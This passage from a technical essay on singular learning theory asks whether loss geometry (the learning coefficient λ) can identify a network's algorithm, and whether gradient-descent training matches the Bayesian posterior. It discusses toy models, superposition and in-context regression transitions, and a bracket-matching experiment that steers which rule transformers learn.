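near a = b = 0. The number κ determines how strongly the components interact. For small a and b, K is close to (a² + b²)/2 whatever κ is, so λ = 1 and the curvatures are always the same. But changing both components by one unit adds an extra loss of log cosh(κ), which is 0 when κ = 0 and 1.3 when κ = 2. In one network the components work separately, and in the other they work together.

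None of these studies identified an algorithm from the geometry. Wang and colleagues called a head an induction head because of where it attended. Ji and colleagues knew that certain components update a stack because they had intervened on them. Infinitely many possible algorithms have λ = 4, so we cannot tell from that value whether an algorithm uses a stack.

### When several explanations fit one network

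Interventions have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a network's behaviour did not single out one mechanistic explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed a test in which one alters the network's internal state and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Even a single algorithm could be located equally well in several places in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable, because an interpretation depends on how much detail one chooses to include, and at one extreme every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself.

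Geometry can help narrow the choice between the explanations only if they predict different geometry. Because they all concern the same trained weights, they share the same λ, and that value alone cannot favour one of them.

Ji and colleagues illustrate redundancy with the formula a + b − a·b. Suppose this is a network's output, where a and b are the strengths of two components and both equal 1. The output is 1 and stays 1 if we delete either component, so each component alone is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly. If we vary one component and hold the other fixed at 1, the output does not change, so λ = 0. If we vary both, the excess loss is proportional to (a − 1)²·(b − 1)², which gives λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2. This joint value shows that each one-component circuit leaves out the backup, but it gives no reason to prefer a to b, because the geometry is the same for both.

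An explanation can also predict a value of λ. If it implies that correct behaviour depends on R independent quantities, and that the loss rises quadratically in each of them, then λ should be R/2, and a different measured value would show that the explanation is wrong. In Pythia-1B, however, the count of constrained directions kept growing as the threshold changed, so there was no definite number to compare with R/2. The test also would not distinguish explanations that differ only in how they divide up the hidden units, since mixing the units of a linear network leaves λ unchanged.

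Ordinary loss geometry also misses some differences that interventions reveal. Ji and colleagues note that one could include interventions in the loss, much as one could add deletions to the data for the two tanh networks. Someone would first have to choose the interventions.

Each of these tests needs a comparison with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, reports that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives. Ji and colleagues could read the nesting depth of brackets from Pythia-1B's activations before any training. High curvature is not a reliable sign of learning either. The average curvature of every component fell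 during training, by a median factor of 9.4, before rising again late in training, so some of the highest values came from a network that could not yet match a single pair of brackets.

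## Whether training picks the algorithm that the posterior favours

The results about λ describe a Bayesian posterior, but engineers train almost all networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in small steps that lower the training loss. The usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples. A training run ends at a single parameter, and Watanabe's theorems don't imply that this parameter will lie where most of the posterior mass is. George Wang and Daniel Murfet used the posterior to steer training in *Patterning*, but they call the link between the two a hypothesis.

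### Why gradient descent is not a sampler

The cubic model, in which w = −1 and w = +1 are equally correct, shows that training and the posterior can favour the same solution to very different degrees. Suppose we draw a starting weight uniformly from [−2, 2] and run gradient descent in tiny steps. The loss has a hump at w = −1/3, so starts to its left end near −1 and starts to its right end near +1. These intervals have lengths 5/3 and 7/3, so the odds are 1.4 to 1 for +1. Gradient descent favours +1, the solution with the lower λ, only because more starting points lie on that side of the hump. More data do not strengthen this preference, whereas the posterior odds for +1 grow as n^(1/4).

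For the linear unit f(x) = a·b·x, the starting point also affects which values of a and b training reaches. Gradient descent in tiny steps changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, with the same factor, so a² − b² stays constant. If the true slope is 1, a run that starts at a = 2, b = 0.1 ends at about a = 2.06, b = 0.49. The posterior doesn't depend on a starting point, and it spreads along the whole hyperbola a·b = 1, weighted by the prior.

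Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent used to estimate λ, samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough. In the cubic model, that means crossing the hump many times. The excess loss at the hump is 0.70, so the waiting time for a crossing grows roughly as exp(0.70·n), a factor of about 10³⁰ at n = 100. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* raises the same problem of unrealistically long running times, and considers it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior.

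SGD is noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats this noise as if it came from a Langevin sampler of a tempered posterior. The argument requires small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that varies slowly as the weights change. But *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that the noise varies with direction and with position in parameter space, and that SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not. In the extreme case, where the labels have no noise and the network fits them all exactly, the gradient of a squared-error loss is zero for every example, so SGD stops at the first parameter it reaches that fits the data.

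*Almost Bayesian* makes a weaker claim that may be closer to the truth, which is that SGD settles into something close to a tempered posterior over the weights it can reach from where it is. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where a fluid can spread only through connected openings. In the cubic model, this would make training Bayesian on each side of the hump but not between the two sides.

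Researchers can also make training look more Bayesian by choosing which runs to keep. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), networks trained with Adam, a variant of SGD, match a Bayesian theory of how attention develops. The match depends on discarding the runs that got stuck in poor minima. Discarding them is reasonable for testing the theory of the good solutions, but it removes the cases in which training and the posterior differ most.

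In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prefer to build the theory around the training process, as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. Such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, could directly explain why a training run ends at one parameter and not another.

### Noise that pulls towards a lower λ

If noise persists after a network has fitted its data, the weights can keep moving among solutions with equal loss. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies where they go. The learner follows the gradient of a fixed training loss, with equal noise in every direction. Larsson lets the gradient become very strong relative to the noise, so the weights stay where the loss is zero but keep moving within that set.

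They do not wander evenly. Noise constantly knocks the weights slightly off the set and the gradient pushes them back. On average, this produces a force along the set towards places where the loss rises less steeply. Larsson's main example is the loss

V = x1^(2k1) · x2^(2k2)

which is zero on both axes. On the x1-axis, the average force towards the crossing at the origin is k1/k2 divided by the distance from it. If k1 is larger than k2, the x2-axis has the lower λ. Weights that start on the x1-axis eventually hit the crossing, and from then on they stay on the x2-axis.

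The two-unit tanh network contains this example. Where the silent line meets the duplicated line, K behaves like P² + Q² + a2²·v⁴, and the last term is Larsson's loss with k1 = 2 for v and k2 = 1 for a2. In the silent-unit network from the opening, the idle unit has incoming weight 5. If K is the loss, then in Larsson's limit that weight would wander until it reached 1, the incoming weight of the working unit, and the network would then stay among the duplicated arrangements, which have λ = 5/4, compared with 3/2 for the silent ones.

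The outcome can differ if the idle unit's incoming weight starts between 0 and 1, because it may reach 0 first. Two lines with equal λ cross there, and in Larsson's calculation the weights then stay at the crossing permanently. The posterior would still favour the duplicated arrangement for large enough n. So even a learner with ideal noise can end up at a parameter that has a lower λ than its neighbours (or an equal λ and higher multiplicity), but not the lowest λ available.

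Larsson derives the limiting motion on each part of the zero-loss set, but does not prove that the actual process converges to it or join the parts into one process. The method also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and noise of equal strength in all directions, which SGD does not have. Still, this kind of motion could lead training to one arrangement of units rather than another that computes the same function.

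### Comparing trained networks with the posterior over functions

Mingard and colleagues ran an early large test of whether training resembles Bayesian inference. They used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd. They did this a million times from different random weights, stopping each run at the first pass through the data with no training errors. They recorded each trained network's function in their coarse-grained sense, which here means its answers on 100 test images. About 10³⁰ such functions are possible.

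To estimate the posterior, they used a Gaussian process that describes the same network in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and drew a million functions from it. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws from the posterior. Most of the probability in both samples fell on the same few tens of functions, and a function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Other optimisers, other architectures and a dataset of film reviews gave similar results.

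The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and used 50 test images. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Average test error was 13.4% after training and 5.80% under the posterior.

Their explanation of the agreement is that the posterior probabilities of functions differ by many orders of magnitude. If one function takes up far more of the weight space than another, a search from a random start will probably reach the larger one first, whatever the details of the search. Training therefore does not have to run long enough to sample the posterior. Random labels make the probabilities less uneven, so the details of the search matter more.

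This explanation gives little reason to expect training and the posterior to agree about arrangements of units. In the two-unit tanh network, the posterior favours the duplicated arrangement by about 11 to 1 at n = 10,000, which is tiny compared with the differences between functions. The experiment tests only the posterior over functions. It recorded only the networks' answers, and the infinitely wide comparison model has no finite set of weights to inspect, so it could not have detected a preference between arrangements.

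Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that the assumption of infinite width does not carry over directly to practical networks. They compare gradient descent with choosing uniformly among all weight settings that fit the training data, which is the same as sampling from the posterior under a uniform prior and noiseless labels. Earlier comparisons disagreed. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the network made no training errors, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics and found that networks in most of the well-fitting volume usually did about as well as those trained with SGD, or better. But Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used large datasets.

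To study the range between, Pakman and colleagues used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1. They estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination makes the walk less likely to enter it again. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, they could estimate how many settings each one contains from how much its chance of being entered had to be reduced. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. The advantage of gradient descent over choosing weights at random generally shrank as the training set grew.

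This fits a result of Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD agreed more closely with the posterior as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. However, the two do not agree for every model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simple relative of a deep network, random weights that fit the data do not generalise well if the network is wide compared with its depth, while weights found by gradient descent do. Training and the posterior therefore lead to different functions in that setting, so their agreement needs checking for each kind of model.

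### Transitions as data accumulate and as training proceeds

As n grows, the posterior can switch from an inaccurate solution with a low λ to an accurate one with a higher λ. During training, networks often change abruptly after long periods in which the loss hardly moves. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) asks whether these changes during training are the same transitions as those in the posterior.

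Their network has to reproduce six input features after squeezing them through two hidden dimensions:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀW·x + b)

Only one feature is active at a time. Each feature has its own column of W, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. In the important solutions, the tips of the arrows are at the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five features and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. Another version of the pentagon always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, which is that feature's average value.

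| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about n = 600. They then sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each value of n and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the asymptotic formula can work at moderate n, at least in a model this small.

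They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started close to a square, and 400 others started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The runs paused at losses that matched the polygons and their variants, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. But SGD did not switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. The runs that left the pentagon went to the version with a constant guess, which has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, so with enough data the posterior gives it less mass than the hexagon.

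Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transition need not be related. Posterior mass can shift between distant regions, whereas SGD has to pass through the weights in between and may meet a barrier. They do propose a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some value of n. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. If the hypothesis holds, the posterior could be used to rule out some training routes, but not to predict which of the remaining routes training takes.

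Liam Carroll and colleagues, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a larger network with 2.65 million weights. It reads a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y) and has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Within a sequence, y is a fixed linear function of x plus noise. The list of coefficients in that function is the sequence's "task", and the training data use only M different tasks. The network can predict y in two ways:

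- It can memorise the M tasks and average over them, with more weight on those that fit the sequence so far. This gives the lowest loss on the training tasks.
- It can use ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while keeping its coefficients small. This ignores the list of tasks and works on new ones too.

With up to 128 tasks, fully trained networks behaved like the memorising method, and with 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first moved towards ridge regression during training and then away from it, and their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

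Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and λ. For intermediate M, memorising has a lower loss but should have a higher λ, so a Bayesian would prefer ridge regression at first and memorising later. Their estimates of λ broadly agree with this. The λ of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the detour first appeared. However, it unexpectedly stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which may mean that the networks memorised the tasks only approximately.

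The explanation substitutes training time for n, the number of examples, and Carroll and colleagues say that the principle justifying this is still unknown. The networks trained on 362 or more tasks are a problem for the explanation. Memorising has a slightly lower loss for any finite number of tasks M, so a Bayesian learner should eventually switch to it, but these networks kept using ridge regression throughout training. They may have been too small or trained too briefly, or training may differ from Bayesian inference in this respect.

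In both experiments, the competing solutions compute different functions and have different losses. Someone who assigns probabilities only to functions could describe all these transitions.

### Two rules for brackets

Solutions that fit the training data equally well bear more directly on the question of algorithms. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed a task with two such solutions in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* A transformer reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and answers true or false. The nesting rule accepts a string if every parenthesis has a proper partner, as in (()()). This means that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right. The equal-count rule requires only equal numbers, so it also accepts ))((.

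Half the training strings satisfy both rules and the other half satisfy neither, so a network can classify every training string correctly with either rule. To find out which rule it learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 held-out strings that satisfy the equal-count rule but not the nesting rule. Accuracy on these strings is the share that the network rejects, so it is 1 for the nesting rule and 0 for the equal-count rule.

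They trained 270 networks that differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay, random starting weights and data order. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, and most followed one of two rules on the held-out strings, nesting or equal counts. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Weight decay moved two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards equal counts, so neither rule is simpler for every architecture.

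Wang and Murfet tried to change which rule the networks learn by changing the mixture of training strings. Both rules fit the data, so on their account the posterior should favour the rule with the lower λ. For 30 of the networks, they used susceptibilities to estimate how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would affect λ. They compared the three networks closest to the nesting rule with the three closest to the equal-count rule, looking for strings with very different effects on the two groups.

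Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. In "almost equal" strings, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and the closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the string as the opening ones. Both rules reject both types, so adding them to the training data provides no evidence about which rule to use.

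The original dataset has 100,000 true strings and 100,000 false. For the almost-nested dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the false strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the almost-equal dataset, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal ones. They intended the first change to raise λ for nesting and the second to raise it for equal counts. They checked this by estimating λ for 15 existing networks on each dataset, then trained 100 new networks per dataset.

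| Training data | Estimated λ, nesting networks | Estimated λ, equal-count networks | Mean accuracy of new networks on held-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | rises substantially | hardly changes | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | falls a lot | falls less | 0.497 |

All 100 new networks learned the equal-count rule on the almost-nested data, and more networks than before learned nesting on the almost-equal data. Both shifts went in the intended direction, and choosing the strings had required no held-out strings except those used to sort the networks by rule. This is an impressive demonstration that one can steer what a network learns through examples that look neutral.

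The evidence about λ is weaker. The almost-nested data changed λ as predicted. The method also predicted that the almost-equal data would raise λ for equal counts, but they lowered it for both rules, and more so for nesting. The difference between the rules still moved in the predicted direction, so the result is consistent with the posterior's preference. Wang and Murfet suggest that the susceptibilities describe very small changes in the data, whereas these changes were large.

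### What the reweighting can and cannot have changed

A more basic problem is that reweighting the strings should not change the exact λ of a perfect solution. K is an average over strings of a quantity that is never negative. The random strings already include both added kinds, about 0.5% almost-nested and 3.7% almost-equal, so the new mixtures multiply the probability of each possible string by a factor between two positive constants. This keeps K within constant factors of its old value, and constant factors do not affect λ.

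The estimates can still change because they measure the loss at a finite scale. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500. With these settings, if a change in the data doubles the curvature in one direction from 1 to 2, the soft-count formula raises the estimate of that direction's contribution to λ from 0.083 to 0.143, although the true contribution is 1/2 both times. The doubling also reduces the posterior mass near the solution by a factor of √2. Over 100 such directions, the factor would be about 10¹⁵. Reweighting can therefore shift the posterior greatly by changing the constant in the volume law, but unlike the effect of a difference in λ, this shift would not keep growing with n.

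Real networks complicate this argument, because a classifier with finite weights never gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. The trained weights are therefore not a perfect solution, and their exact λ could depend on the mixture. Whether or not it does, it is safer to describe the first intervention as lowering the posterior mass near the nesting solutions than as raising λ.

The posterior may also have had little to do with the result. Changing the data changes every gradient from the first step on, and the two types of added string differ in how easily a half-trained network could reject them. In an almost-nested string, the closing parentheses read so far outnumber the opening ones only at the last two positions, so a network that checks for nesting errors has few to detect. In an almost-equal string, they often do so at many positions. The totals differ by two in both types,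 so rejecting either by counting is about equally hard. Gradient descent might therefore produce a network that counts on the first dataset and one that checks for nesting errors on the second, because that lowers the loss fastest. This explanation predicts both shifts without using λ.

Other results from the same task show that the path of training can matter. Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay classified held-out strings by the first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have used this rule on the training strings, because it misclassifies half the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the training strings. Other one-layer networks went through a similar phase, then switched to the equal-count rule.

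One could test the gradient explanation by adding other strings that are hard to reject by nesting but have little effect on the estimated λ. If these also pushed networks towards equal counts, λ would not be needed to explain the result. The reverse test would use a dataset that changes the estimated λ but not early training.

The functional view can also describe the choice between the two rules, because they disagree on ))(( and so are different functions. If the networks answered only true or false, the odds between the two exact rules would be the same on all three datasets, because both rules get every label right. But the networks output probabilities, and functions close to one rule can have higher loss on almost-nested strings than functions close to the other. The mixture of strings can therefore affect how probable each function is, and this explanation doesn't depend on how a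 network implements either rule.

### An experiment in which the functions agree everywhere

An experiment to separate the two views would need competing solutions that agree on every possible input, including those left out of training. Held-out accuracy would then be the same for all of them, so researchers would need another way to sort the trained networks, for example by deleting units. They would also need to find the posterior mass around each type of solution, either with a sampler that moves between the types or by exact calculation.

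Varying the amount of data would then be more informative than changing the mixture. If the odds among trained networks grew with the amount of data at the rate that the difference in λ predicts, the share of starting points that lead to each solution could hardly explain it. Some runs should use different amounts of noise and continue long after the network has fitted the data, because the pull that Larsson describes acts only while the weights keep moving.

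The noisy Turing machines of Murfet and Troiani would suit such a test. One could start gradient descent from random noisy codes and count how often it finds the machine that stops at the first A and how often it finds the machine that switches state at every B. If training follows the posterior, the ratio of the two counts should grow as n^(3/4), and reordering the rows on the tape should slow that growth to n^(1/4).

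The bracket task might provide a test closer to practice. Among the networks with attention heads that track nesting, Li and colleagues found that 81% had only heads whose behaviour depends on the final symbol, 9% had only heads that always attend to nesting errors, and 8% had both kinds. Networks that follow the nesting rule can therefore differ internally. Strings of at most 16 parentheses give 131,070 possible inputs, few enough to check that two networks answer all of them identically. Their output probabilities would still differ slightly, so one would also have to match those or show that the differences are too small to account for the networks' shares of the posterior.
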